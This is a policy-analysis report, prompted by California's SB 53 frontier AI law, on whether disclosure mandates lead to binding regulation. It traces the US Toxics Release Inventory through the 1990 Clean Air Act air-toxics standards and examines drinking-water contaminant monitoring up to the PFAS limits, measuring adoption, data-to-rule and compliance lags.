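# Whether disclosure rules have led to binding regulation, and how quickly

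## The question and how the years are counted

Mandatory disclosure is regulation that requires companies or public bodies to report facts about their activities, such as what a factory releases into the air, what a company earns, or what side effects a drug has had. It doesn't limit the activities themselves, so a factory that reports a large release of solvent has obeyed the law and may release as much again next year. In the United States, the method goes back to the securities laws of the 1930s. According to *The Law and Economics of Environmental Information as Regulation* (Case 2001), it spread through health, safety and environmental law in the 1960s and 1970s and grew still more prominent in the 1980s and 1990s, when policymakers wanted something cheaper than direct limits.

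Supporters of a new reporting law often call it a first step, arguing that the reports will teach lawmakers enough to set limits on the activity and that lawmakers will then set them. The claim is current again because of SB 53, California's 2025 law on developers of the largest AI models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as a way to build the evidence for future regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants much stricter law, calls SB 53 "a good first step" in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes it in roughly the same way, but praises it for how little it requires.

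Seven histories help show whether disclosure rules lead to binding regulation: toxic releases, drinking water, climate, company finance, drugs, shipping and coal mines. How quickly regulation follows also matters, particularly to people with short timelines, who expect AI that can match or exceed human experts in most work within a few years.

### Two expectations

The expectation that disclosure will be a first step towards limits is a claim about politics as much as about knowledge. Legislators who lack the votes for a limit may still be able to pass a reporting duty, because it costs firms little and forbids nothing. The reports then show how large the problem is and who is responsible for it. The agency that collects them also acquires forms, staff and a list of firms, so a later legislature can add a limit to an existing system. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article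 that is on the whole sceptical of reporting laws, calls this a "pre-regulatory mechanism" and credits California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about cancer-causing chemicals, with leading directly to new state and federal rules. Industry lobbyists fear the same sequence and call it a slippery slope. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that reporting leads to limits only if the information persuades policymakers to act. How reassuring that is depends on how easily one thinks policymakers are persuaded. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that transparency is a "necessary precondition" for stronger instruments, which could be true even if most reporting laws never led to any.

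The substitute expectation is that the reporting duty takes the place of the limit. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), two law professors, start from what they call trouble stories, in which a family loses its house or a patient dies and the public wants something done. Disclosure costs the treasury almost nothing and looks easy, and the firms concerned seldom fight it hard because they prefer it to anything harsher. The US Senate passed the Truth-in-Lending Act of 1968, a flagship disclosure law for consumer credit, by 92 votes to 0. Passing such a law shows the public that lawmakers have acted, which eases the pressure on them. In a later book, quoted in Cato Institute's *Too Much Information*, the same pair write that disclosure mandates can "deter lawmakers from adopting better regulation". Lauren Willis, another law professor, calls disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating" in The Regulatory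 Review's *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (2015). People who hold this expectation do not all regret the missing limit. Willis wants laws that stop firms from using fine print to take away customers' rights, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider, in The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), think that often nothing need replace a disclosure rule that does not work.

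The two expectations differ most clearly after a scandal, which should produce a limit, shaped partly by the figures already on file, if reporting is a first step, but only a longer form if reporting is a substitute. Ben-Shahar and Schneider predict the longer form, since in their account the scope of disclosure mandates only ever expands. *Governance by Transparency*, the opening chapter of a book on eighteen disclosure policies, predicts instead that reporting rules are more likely to weaken than to improve, because the firms that report have stronger motives and more influence than the scattered people who use the information. In this report, a rollback is the later repeal or weakening of a reporting duty or a limit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that early policy choices create lasting path dependence. Both camps could agree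 with that, but they disagree about what early reporting rules lead to.

### What counts as a rule

A **disclosure regime** is a law or programme whose main duty is to report or publish information, to the public or to a government body. For example, a law may require a cereal manufacturer to print the sugar content on the box without limiting how much sugar the cereal contains. A **procedural duty** requires the manufacturer to do something about its own conduct without setting a limit on that conduct, such as keeping and following a written hygiene plan or submitting to an audit. A **binding rule** is an enforceable limit on conduct, such as a ban on a particular colouring, an emission limit or a safety standard. **Escalation** is the step from a disclosure regime to a binding rule on the same activity.

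Other writers classify regulation differently. Casper and colleagues use only two categories, "substantive" regulation of what developers may do, such as ingredient bans, and "process" regulation of how they do it, such as nutrition facts. Audits and hygiene plans would count as process regulation. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* defines information-forcing regulation more narrowly, requiring that the law impose no further burden that depends on what the reports contain. This excludes permit applications, because an official uses them to decide whether a plant may open.

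The middle category is needed because procedural duties can change behaviour a good deal. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead, but it does not require them to change a project, whatever the study finds. Agencies often change projects anyway. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* attributes this mainly to the length and cost of a full study, which an agency can avoid by promising at the outset to reduce the damage.

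Only limits count as escalation here, because almost any amendment to a reporting law can pass for tougher regulation. In 2000 a US Senate committee investigated a series of crashes in which Firestone tyres failed and vehicles, many of them Ford Explorers, rolled over. The final count was 271 deaths. Congress could not settle how to mandate safer car design, so in November it passed the TREAD Act, which gave buyers ratings of each model's tendency to roll over, from one star to five. In 2005 Congress required the stars to appear on showroom stickers by September 2007 and directed regulators to issue a minimum performance standard for rollovers. Both measures are binding law, but the sticker rule only expands a reporting duty. A manufacturer could comply with it while selling a one-star car, so only the order for a performance standard counts as escalation.

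The words "on the same activity" also exclude the TREAD Act's requirement for tyre-pressure sensors by 2003. This is a product requirement, but it concerns tyres and has no bearing on whether a vehicle is top-heavy. Counting it would make escalation on rollovers look immediate.

SB 53 still counts as a disclosure rule. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that a company must follow whatever safety plan it publishes, which makes following the plan a procedural duty. But Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that the law does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovers in its own system.

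### Three ways to count the years

Suppose a country passes a law in 2000 requiring dry cleaners to report how much solvent they release. The ministry and the industry argue for years over the forms, and the first figures come out in 2008. In 2010 parliament passes a second law ordering the ministry to cap releases. The ministry writes the cap, and the first dry cleaners have to meet it in 2015.

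| Measure | Starts with | Ends with | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag | The law that created the reporting | The law, treaty or regulation that set or ordered the first binding rule | 2000 to 2010: 10 years |
| Data-to-rule lag | The first published data | That same law, treaty or regulation | 2008 to 2010: 2 years |
| Compliance lag | The law that created the reporting | The date when the first regulated party had to meet a limit | 2000 to 2015: 15 years |

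The scheme can look fast or slow depending on which interval is counted. Parliament acted within two years of seeing the figures, but fifteen years passed between the first law and the first dry cleaner with a limit to meet. The data-to-rule lag measures how quickly lawmakers respond to information they have, and it leaves out the eight years they took to get it. The compliance lag matters most to someone who lives above a dry cleaner. The adoption lag is the easiest of the three to establish, because statutes are dated, and probably the fairest for comparing legislatures.

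Each measure has awkward cases. If the ministry never writes the cap, the adoption lag is still ten years, because parliament ordered a limit, but the compliance lag has no end. The compliance lag also runs only to the first regulated party's compliance date, though the last dry cleaner may have another decade to comply. The data-to-rule lag is negative when a legislature adopts a limit before anyone has published a figure. The figures then cannot have persuaded the legislature, though the prospect of them might have.

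For car rollovers, the adoption lag is five years, from the TREAD Act in 2000 to the order for a standard in 2005. The data-to-rule lag is four years, counted from the ratings of 2001. Neither figure includes the time regulators then needed to write the standard and manufacturers needed to meet it. The starting point can also shift by a year, because *Governance by Transparency* dates the act to November 2000 in its narrative but lists the policy under 2001 in a table.

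### Followed, or caused

Three questions apply to every case. Did a binding rule follow? How long did it take? Would the rule have come anyway?

Disclosure may have worked even if no binding rule followed. Case notes that disclosure can complement government standards or replace them, and that in its pure form it replaces them, as firms clean up to satisfy the investors, customers and neighbours who read the reports. If this works, there may be little left to limit. If it fails, we would still expect no limit, because disclosure was serving as the substitute for one. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of what happened to emissions or accidents.

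The hardest question by far is whether the rule would have come anyway. A rule *followed* a disclosure regime if it came after the regime and covered the same activity. The regime helped *cause* the rule if, without the reporting, the rule would have come later, been weaker, or never come at all. Ben-Shahar and Schneider raise the same difficulty about food. Americans moved towards low-fat products around the time nutrition labels became compulsory, but tastes may already have been changing, and manufacturers of low-fat food were advertising heavily.

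In regulation, the usual complication is a **trigger event**, a disaster, scandal or court ruling that puts a rule on the political agenda. One trigger event can lead to both the reporting law and, some years later, the limit. In that case, the reporting comes before the limit but doesn't cause it.

The rollover case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of public attention. *Governance by Transparency* credits transparency with ending a generation of industry lobbying against a rollover standard. The mechanism it describes is believable. Manufacturers sped up the introduction of stability control, which uses sensors to trigger corrective braking, and the share of new vehicles with the technology rose from under 5 percent in 2000 to 20 percent in 2005. A standard became easier to accept because the equipment was already going into cars. But the chapter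 says manufacturers were spurred by both the new star ratings and the national attention that rollovers received in 2000, and the attention came first. The ratings probably helped, but this record doesn't show how much. The case also gives some support to both expectations, since the ratings began as a compromise in place of a standard and, five years on, had arguably made one easier to pass.

In other cases, some evidence can reduce the doubt about whether disclosure led to the limit. A link is more likely if lawmakers cited the reported figures, or if the limit fell on the substances or firms singled out in the reports. It is less likely if a draft limit was already circulating before the reporting law, or if a neighbouring country adopted the same limit at the same time without any reports. None of this is proof, since politicians can cite a figure to support something they had already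 decided to do.

The seven histories are prominent and well documented, and their laws differ in who receives the reports, how detailed the reports are, and whether the law named a next step in advance. But a reporting law that led nowhere is less likely to become famous or to attract a historian. *Governance by Transparency* has a similar limitation because it covers mature, well-studied policies instead of a random sample. Even if a limit followed in most of the seven cases, that would not show that a limit follows most reporting laws.

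## The US Toxics Release Inventory and the 1990 air-toxics law

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public register of the toxic chemicals that American factories release into air, water and land each year. Congress created it in 1986 and in 1990 ordered limits on air emissions of 189 pollutants. The list included toluene, a common solvent that factories had reported releasing to the air in larger amounts than any other chemical. A binding rule therefore followed fairly quickly, but it is much less clear that the register caused it, because members of Congress had already been proposing tighter air-pollution laws during the 1980s.

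### What factories had to report

On 3 December 1984 a storage tank burst at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, and more than 30 metric tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, drifted over nearby homes. *Danger Downwind* (Poje, Dean and Burke 1989), a report for the National Wildlife Federation, puts the toll at nearly 3,000 dead and 100,000 permanently disabled. Abell's *Emergency Planning and Community Right to Know* describes the American law of the same name as Congress's response to the disaster. More than 30 states and scores of counties had already passed similar laws when the President signed the federal one on 17 October 1986.

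Much of the act dealt with accidents. Companies had to give state and local emergency committees a list of the extremely hazardous chemicals on their sites so that the committees could plan for a leak. Section 313, which created the inventory, covered routine releases too. A factory that lost a little solvent through a leaky valve every day had to add up the year's losses and report them.

Section 313 applied to manufacturers with ten or more full-time employees that handled a listed chemical above a threshold. For 1987, the first year, the threshold was 75,000 pounds for a chemical that a factory made, imported or processed, and 10,000 pounds for one it used in any other way. The higher threshold dropped to 50,000 pounds for 1988 and 25,000 from 1989. The list included 308 chemicals and 20 chemical classes. According to the federal Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Toxic Release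 Inventory (TRI), 1989. Data file*, the first version consisted of chemicals that New Jersey and Maryland had listed for similar purposes. For each chemical, the factory had to report to the state and EPA how many pounds it released to air, water, land and underground wells, and how many it shipped elsewhere for treatment or disposal, but Section 313 did not limit any of these amounts.

EPA made the data available to the public on microfiche in more than 4,000 libraries and in an online database at the National Library of Medicine. It also published a national report that named the factories with the largest releases.

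The coverage had large gaps. Federal sites such as munitions factories did not have to report, and neither did petroleum tank farms, incinerators or dry cleaners. EPA had expected as many as 30,000 facilities to file, but only about 17,500 did in the first round. The agency later estimated that up to a third of the facilities required to report were not doing so.

The totals could also mislead. When EPA (1989) announced the first results, it reported that 9.7 billion pounds had been released to water, but 95 percent of that was sodium sulfate, a salt that the agency had by then judged to cause no significant harm and proposed to drop from the list. The figure for the following year was 0.36 billion. For air releases, the weight of a chemical doesn't show who breathed it or at what concentration. As William Reilly, EPA's administrator, said, "Release does not equal exposure." American factories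 reported releasing 148,181 pounds of methyl isocyanate to the air in 1987, roughly twice the minimum estimate for the Bhopal leak, but they released it over a year instead of a night.

### From the first figures to a new Clean Air Act

EPA published the reporting form in February 1988, sixteen months after the reporting requirement became law. The first reports were due on 1 July 1988, and by 22 February 1989 EPA had a computer summary of them. The National Wildlife Federation obtained the summary and used it to produce *Danger Downwind*, published on 22 March 1989, which counted 2.4 billion pounds of toxic releases to the air in 1987.

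Poje and colleagues contrasted that number with the government's record. The Clean Air Act was more than eighteen years old, yet EPA had set emission standards for only seven toxic air pollutants, and only one of these, benzene, was among the 25 chemicals that factories emitted in the largest quantities. They called the existing programme "a total failure" and asked Congress for a long statutory list of pollutants, standards based on the best available control technology, limits on small sources such as dry cleaners, and an independent board to investigate chemical accidents. On the same day, Congressman Mickey Leland (1989) cited the 2.4 billion figure at a press conference to demand stronger legislation.

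EPA followed on 12 April with its own, higher total of 2.7 billion pounds released to the air. "The data tell us that we need a new Clean Air Act," Reilly said, and he promised that the administration would introduce one. In June, shortly before it did, Congressman Henry Waxman published preliminary estimates of cancer risk around individual plants. The Los Angeles Times' *High Risks of Cancer Found at 205 Plant Sites* contrasted the 2.7 billion pounds with the number of chemicals for which EPA had set ceilings, which was seven.

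President George H. W. Bush announced the plan on 12 June 1989. Garrett and Winner (1992) trace its path through Congress in *Legislative History of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*. The administration's bill reached the House in July and the Senate in August. It already contained the main features of the later law on toxic emissions, with technology-based standards for large sources of 191 pollutants. The Senate took its own provisions on toxic emissions from a bill Senator Durenberger had introduced in April. In January 1990 Bush threatened to veto the Senate's wider clean-air bill because of its cost, and Senate leaders spent February privately negotiating a cheaper version with the administration. The Senate passed its bill by 89 to 11 in April, and the House passed its own by 401 to 21 in May. The Clean Air Act Amendments became law on 15 November 1990.

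### What the 1990 law changed

EPA had held the power to limit toxic air pollutants since 1970. Under the old section 112 of the Clean Air Act, the agency was supposed to list hazardous pollutants and set standards that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". Over the next twenty years, it listed eight pollutants and regulated some sources of seven of them.

*Regulation of Hazardous Emissions* (Garrett and Winner, 1992) attributes much of the delay to the phrase "ample margin of safety." EPA had found no level of exposure to a carcinogen that it could call harmless, so some environmental groups argued that the phrase required zero emissions, which would have put many large industries out of business. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about vinyl chloride, that EPA did not have to require zero emissions but could not consider cost or feasibility when it decided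 the minimum level of protection. EPA therefore had to decide how much cancer risk was acceptable before it could regulate anything, and opponents took many of its standards to court.

The 1990 law postponed that argument. Congress wrote the list of 189 pollutants into the statute, so EPA no longer had to justify listing each one. For the first round of standards, Congress also replaced the health test with one based on what the cleanest plants were already doing. EPA had to sort large emitters into industrial categories and set a standard for each category. A plant counted as large, or "major", if it could emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons a year of any combination.

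In an industry with 100 existing plants, EPA would find the 12 that controlled emissions best and take their average. Every existing plant then had to do at least that well, and a new plant had to match the best-controlled plant of its kind. Lawyers call this standard "maximum achievable control technology". EPA could set a milder standard for small sources. Eight years after setting each standard for large plants, the agency had to examine the remaining health risk and tighten the limits if necessary, and that review brought back the old argument about safety.

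Congress also set a timetable:

| Deadline after the 1990 law | Standards EPA had to issue |
|---|---|
| 2 years | At least 40 industrial categories |
| 4 years | At least 25 percent of all listed categories |
| 7 years | A further 25 percent |
| 10 years | All remaining categories |

Existing plants could have up to three more years to comply with each standard. If EPA missed a deadline, the affected plants' permits had to contain limits equivalent to the missing standard. A company that cut its emissions by 90 percent from 1987 levels before EPA proposed a standard gained a six-year extension.

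### When the limits arrived

EPA missed its deadlines from the start. It was supposed to publish its list of industrial categories by November 1991, but *Major Titles of the 1990 Clean Air Act* dates the first list to July 1992. The first 40 standards were due in November 1992, but EPA had issued none by then.

The first rule took effect on 22 September 1993 and covered about 25,000 dry cleaners (EPA, 1993). It concerned perchloroethylene, the most widely used dry-cleaning solvent. EPA (1993) required cleaners to add refrigerated condensers, which capture solvent vapour, to machines without emission controls, and banned new machines that wash and dry clothes in separate drums. The smallest shops did not need condensers but had to find and repair leaks. By EPA's later count, dry cleaners had cut their emissions of the solvent by about 15,000 tons a year, although state programmes, newer machines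 and alternative solvents contributed to the fall.

A rule for the chemical industry followed on 1 March 1994, requiring about 370 plants to cut emissions of 112 pollutants by 88 percent overall. New plants had to comply at once and existing ones within three years. EPA (1994) expected the rule to remove 506,000 tons a year, or about a billion pounds, which is more than the 886 million pounds of air releases that *Danger Downwind* had counted for the entire chemical industry in 1987. Either the factories had underreported their releases or EPA had overestimated the rule's effect.

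EPA took another decade to finish the remaining rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Clean Air Act* (2006) that EPA completed the last of its 96 rules for major sources in 2004, four years late. The rules covered 158 industrial categories. EPA met the statutory deadline for only four of these categories and was more than two years late for 63. An existing plant under one of the last rules might not have had to comply until 2007, more than twenty years after Congress created the inventory.

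EPA was slower to regulate small sources. By April 2006 it had issued only 16 of the 70 standards required for them, all late, and a court had given it until June 2009 to finish. In 2002 small stationary sources emitted 30 percent of all toxic air pollution and vehicles 41 percent, while the major plants that EPA regulated first emitted 20 percent. EPA officials told GAO that they had addressed the greatest risks, but GAO found no reliable data on how much the rules had reduced risk. EPA treated toxic emissions as less urgent than smog, and in 2005 the air-toxics programme received 12 percent of the agency's clean-air funding, down from 18 or 19 percent a few years earlier. Senior officials admitted that the programme's agenda depended largely on who sued over missed deadlines.

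EPA's slowness matters for the compliance lag, but the other two measures stop at the statute:

| Measure | Starts with | Ends with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag | Right-to-know law, October 1986 | Clean Air Act Amendments, November 1990 | 4 years 1 month |
| Data-to-rule lag | First figures, February to April 1989 | Clean Air Act Amendments, November 1990 | 19 to 21 months |
| Compliance lag, with dry cleaners | Right-to-know law, October 1986 | Dry-cleaner rule in force, September 1993 | 6 years 11 months |
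| Compliance lag, with chemical plants | Right-to-know law, October 1986 | Chemical-plant rule for new plants, March 1994 | 7 years 4 months |

The compliance lag has two rows because dry cleaners had never had to report to the inventory. Their solvent was on its list, and manufacturers reported releasing 28 million pounds of it to the air in 1987. On a strict reading of "the same activity", the lag should be measured to when an industry that did report, such as chemicals, had to comply. This changes the lag by five months at most, unless it is measured to the 1997 deadline for existing chemical plants, which adds three years.

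The 1990 law is a better end point for measuring the adoption lag than the new benzene standards EPA issued under the old section 112 in 1989, because the law covered most of the pollutants that had gone unregulated. Benzene already had a federal standard. EPA had also proposed the new standards in 1988, before anyone had published a figure from the inventory, and it was acting on the vinyl chloride ruling.

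### How much the inventory contributed

Garrett and Winner are fairly definite that the data mattered. They say EPA had done so little before 1990 mainly because of legal complications over the margin of safety and a widespread belief that toxic emissions were a local problem, mostly for workers and others close to the source, whom workplace rules already protected. In their account, the first inventory showed the extent of the emissions nationwide and increased public pressure to regulate them. They cite the Senate committee's report on the bill, so some lawmakers gave this explanation at the time.

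The public record fits their account. Within about two months of EPA's first summary, an environmental group, a congressman and the head of EPA had all used the figures to demand a new law. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* still cited the 2.7 billion pounds as evidence that the problem was widespread. This evidence does not show that the figures changed any votes.

The text of the statute is perhaps better evidence, because it borrows from the right-to-know law. Congress told EPA to base its first list of substances for accident prevention on the list of extremely hazardous substances published under the 1986 act. The extension for companies that cut emissions early used 1987 as its baseline, probably because that was the first year for which factories had reported. The statute also defined major sources by weight, with thresholds of 10 and 25 tons, and the inventory supplied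 figures by weight. Those figures gave at least a rough idea of which plants emitted the most, though they could not have settled what level of exposure was safe.

The opposing argument begins with events before the inventory existed. In June 1985, EPA announced a national strategy on toxic air pollutants, which its administrator called "a serious problem" (EPA 1985). In February 1987, more than a year before the first inventory reports were due, an EPA study ranked these pollutants among the leading environmental causes of cancer and estimated that 20 of them caused more than 2,000 cases a year. The agency therefore already knew about the danger, although a cancer estimate from a national model probably affected the public less than a list of local factories.

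Bush's plan also had older origins. According to EPA's introduction to its summary of the law, the plan built on proposals that members of Congress had made during the 1980s. The White House (1989) presented it as the fulfilment of a major campaign promise, and Bush had won the election in November 1988, three months before EPA had its summary of the inventory figures. The plan targeted acid rain and urban smog as well as toxic emissions. The inventory offered little on the first two, either of which might have been enough to get a clean-air bill through Congress. Only six days after EPA's announcement, Durenberger introduced the bill that supplied the Senate's provisions on toxic emissions. Drafting must have begun before the announcement, though perhaps not before the figures started to circulate in February.

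The old programme's failure was another reason to legislate, and it was evident without new data. EPA had regulated only seven pollutants in twenty years, while some states had regulated hundreds under their own programmes. The inventory could not remove the legal obstacle either, because even with complete emissions data EPA could not have determined what counted as an ample margin of safety. Congress dealt with that by changing the legal test.

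Bhopal also complicates the link between disclosure and regulation, because it helped trigger both kinds of law. It led to the reporting duty in 1986, and *Danger Downwind* still cited it in 1989 to argue for stronger controls on accidents. The 1990 law created the accident investigation board that the Federation had asked for and ordered new rules on preventing chemical releases. Bhopal alone might well have led to those provisions. Standards for everyday emissions are less closely connected to the disaster, and the inventory provided new evidence of that problem, which Bhopal had not revealed.

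A new Clean Air Act was likely around 1990 with or without the inventory. Controls on toxic emissions also seemed likely, given the bills already in circulation, but the inventory's figures made it harder to defend a short list of pollutants or another decade of case-by-case decisions. The inventory probably made the law broader and perhaps brought it earlier. The four-year adoption lag is a poor guide to how long disclosure takes to produce a limit from scratch, because much of the political work was done before factories filed their first reports.

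### What changed without limits

Some companies promised to cut their releases before any law required it. Monsanto's chief executive had announced a 90 percent reduction in the company's toxic air emissions by 1992, and *Danger Downwind* urged other firms to copy it. An EPA chronology lists such a pledge under 1989, from a major chemical corporation it does not name, and records that the company later met it. EPA also used the inventory data to negotiate 80 percent cuts in toxic air emissions from the 40 worst plants in the country, according to its *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available* (1990).

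A voluntary programme called 33/50 took the same approach to more firms. It asked industry to reduce releases and transfers of 17 high-priority chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995 (Grayson 1992, *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990*). EPA (1991) announced in July 1991 that more than 200 companies had signed up and promised cuts of over 200 million pounds. It is hard to tell how much publicity drove these promises, because companies made them while Congress was debating binding limits or after it had ordered them. A firm that expected a standard had good reason to start early, particularly since the 1990 law offered a six-year extension for doing so.

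Factories reported 6.2 billion pounds of releases and transfers for 1988, almost 11 percent less than for 1987, and Grayson puts the 1989 total at 5.7 billion. Releases to the air fell from 2.7 billion pounds in 1987 to 2.43 billion in 1988.

EPA warned at the time against taking the decline at face value. It attributed more than 66 percent of the reduction at the ten facilities with the largest decreases to better estimates and a better understanding of what they had to report. Ten facilities are too small and unusual a sample to apply that share to the whole country, but real reductions should have been easiest to find there. Only 10 percent of facilities had filed the optional section on reducing waste. Up to a third of factories were missing from the register, so a change of a few percent from one year to the next could as easily have come from changes in which factories reported as from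 changes in emissions.

EPA also expanded the inventory after 1986 by adding chemicals and industries, including a large extension to new industries in 1998 (*Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program*). Ben-Shahar and Schneider would have predicted this growth, but would have been less likely to predict the limits on toxic air emissions that Congress added in 1990.

Li (2019), in *Information Disclosure and Regulatory Activities*, used that extension to study how the inventory affected enforcement of the Clean Air Act. Some plants had to report only because they were above the size threshold or because their industry joined the scheme in 1998, which let Li separate the effect of reporting from other differences between plants. Regulators carried out significantly fewer enforcement activities at plants that reported, and did not seem to respond when a plant's reported releases changed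 from year to year.

Li interprets this as a division of labour, in which neighbours and other readers of the data put pressure on the reporting plants, which supports the regulators' work. That may be right, and it would be a sensible use of a small inspection budget. But the substitute expectation, that reporting takes the place of some enforcement even after limits exist, would predict the same result. It is harder to explain as careful targeting why regulators did not respond to yearly changes, since a plant whose releases had doubled would be an obvious place to inspect. EPA said in 1990 that it used the inventory to choose where to inspect. If it also did so later, it seems to have paid more attention to whether a plant was in the inventory than to the plant's latest report.

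## US drinking-water monitoring, where few listed chemicals became regulated

The Toxics Release Inventory is well known partly because limits followed it. American drinking-water law allows a fairer count of how often limits follow, because its record includes chemicals that never got one. Since 1996, the law has required EPA to list chemicals that might need a limit, order water suppliers to test for some of them, and then decide whether to set one. By September 2026, EPA had listed 209 chemicals or groups of chemicals and set enforceable standards for two of them, PFOA and PFOS. Both belong to PFAS, a family of very durable industrial chemicals often called "forever chemicals". EPA had also limited four other PFAS that it had not listed individually, and it now wants to withdraw those limits.

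### From a list to a limit

The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 let EPA decide whether to regulate contaminants beyond an initial set, and by 1985 the agency had added very few. In 1986 Congress imposed quotas, ordering EPA to regulate 83 contaminants within three years and 25 more every three years after that. The number of regulated contaminants rose from 23 in 1986 to 84 in 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* (2024). Utilities and state regulators complained that the quotas ignored risk. After the parasite Cryptosporidium got into Milwaukee's water supply and caused a disease outbreak in 1993, Congress began to ask whether the quotas had distracted EPA from more dangerous contaminants. The 1996 amendments replaced the quotas with a sequence of steps for deciding which contaminants to regulate.

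Every five years EPA publishes a Contaminant Candidate List of unregulated contaminants that may need a limit. EPA started with about 7,500 substances for the third list, in 2009, and kept 116.

EPA also issues a monitoring rule every five years, normally limited to 30 contaminants. All water systems serving more than 10,000 people and a sample of smaller ones must test for these contaminants, and EPA pays the smaller systems' laboratory costs. EPA publishes the results, and water systems must include them in their reports to customers. This monitoring is the disclosure regime, since the systems don't have to remove what they find.

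Every five years, EPA must then decide whether to regulate each of at least five listed contaminants. It can decide to regulate a contaminant only if the contaminant may harm health, it occurs often enough and at high enough levels to be a public health concern, and, "in the sole judgment of the Administrator", a limit offers a meaningful opportunity to reduce the risk.

Once EPA decides to regulate a chemical, it has 24 months to propose a standard and another 18 to finalise it, with a possible nine-month extension. Suppliers then usually have three years to comply, and EPA can allow two more. Even without extensions, suppliers may not have to meet the limit until six and a half years after the decision.

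### Three rates from one programme

In its *Report on the Chemical Regulation Process Under the Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026), Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an advocacy group that considers the candidate list close to useless, counted 209 listed chemicals or groups, 122 monitored chemicals and 41 final decisions. Three of the decisions were to regulate. Two of those have led to standards, but the third concerned perchlorate, which still has no standard.

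| Rate | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 2 standards out of 209 listed | How often a candidate has ended up with a limit |
| 1.6% | 2 standards out of 122 monitored | How often a limit has followed once suppliers had to test and report |
| About 7% | 3 decisions to regulate out of 41 final decisions | How often EPA has chosen to regulate when it reached a decision |

The 1.6 percent rate best measures escalation because it counts only chemicals that someone had to report on. The 1 percent rate includes chemicals that no supplier had to test for. The 7 percent rate leaves out all chemicals EPA has not yet decided on, so the agency could raise it by delaying decisions not to regulate.

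The two lower rates may still rise a little. The 209 include new entries on the sixth list, which EPA published as a draft in April 2026. The 122 include lithium and 29 PFAS that suppliers tested for between 2023 and 2025, and EPA released the last of those results only in August 2026.

Other sources support most of PEER's counts. The Congressional Research Service gives the same sizes for the first five lists, and EPA's notice confirms the latest nine refusals to regulate. PEER's total of 122 chemicals looks slightly low. Its breakdown of the five monitoring rules contains 136 entries, and seven chemicals appear twice, which should leave 129. The Congressional Research Service also counts five more chemicals in the first rule than PEER does. With these corrections, the rate is still about 1.5 percent. One claim in PEER's press release, *EPA’s “Historic Action” to Curb Microplastics in Drinking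 Water Meaningless* (2026), is less reliable. It states that EPA refused to regulate in 30 of its 31 final decisions on monitored chemicals, but suppliers had monitored both PFOA and PFOS, and EPA decided to regulate both.

EPA can also regulate contaminants that are not on the candidate list, according to the law firm Williams Mullen. The number of regulated contaminants rose from 83 in 1995 to 100 in 2024. Six of the 17 additions were PFAS, and EPA added the other 11 under other parts of the act. The 17 additions in almost thirty years are far fewer than the 61 that EPA made in six years when Congress set quotas.

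### The other four PFAS

The counts differ most on decisions to regulate. PEER counts three since 1996, while the Congressional Research Service counts seven. Those seven are presumably perchlorate and the six PFAS in a rule that EPA issued in April 2024. That rule limits PFOA and PFOS to 4 parts per trillion each. It limits PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA (GenX) to 10 parts per trillion each, and sets a combined limit for mixtures of those three with PFBS.

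PEER leaves out the last four because EPA had listed them only as part of the PFAS group and because PEER believes EPA never made an explicit decision on them. EPA did make one in April 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, and is now proposing to rescind it (EPA 2026). Including the four raises the share of decisions in favour of regulation to about 16 percent (7 of 45) and the share of listed chemicals with standards to about 3 percent (6 of 213).

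These four limits may not last. In March 2023 EPA saved time by proposing the decision and the limits together, with one round of public comment. It now argues that the act requires two rounds, one after the other (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program 2026). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, responds that EPA has misread the act (NRDC 2026). EPA may have chosen its argument partly because the act forbids it to weaken a drinking-water standard when revising it. If the limits were unlawful from the start, EPA can say that it is correcting a mistake.

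A federal appeals court refused in January 2026 to strike down the four limits without a full hearing, and it heard oral arguments in September, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. EPA had not finalised its proposal to rescind them by 21 November 2026 (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*), so the limits remain law. EPA has said that it may regulate the same chemicals again, possibly more strictly. If EPA rescinds the limits, the step it took to move faster will have made that possible.

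### PFOA and perchlorate by date

On 2 May 2012, EPA ordered water suppliers to monitor for PFOA, which they did from January 2013 to December 2015 (EPA's *Third Unregulated Contaminant Monitoring Rule*). EPA decided to regulate PFOA in March 2021, proposed a limit in March 2023 and published the final standard in April 2024. Suppliers have until April 2029 to comply. A second EPA proposal, also not final in November 2026, would keep the limit but let eligible suppliers apply to extend their deadline to April 2031, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

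| Measure | Starts with | Ends with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag, whole programme | 1996 law | PFAS standard, April 2024 | About 28 years |
| Adoption lag, PFOA alone | Monitoring order, May 2012 | PFAS standard, April 2024 | 12 years |
| Data-to-rule lag | End of testing, December 2015 | PFAS standard, April 2024 | 8 years 4 months |
| Compliance lag, PFOA alone | Monitoring order, May 2012 | Compliance date, April 2029 | 16 years 11 months |

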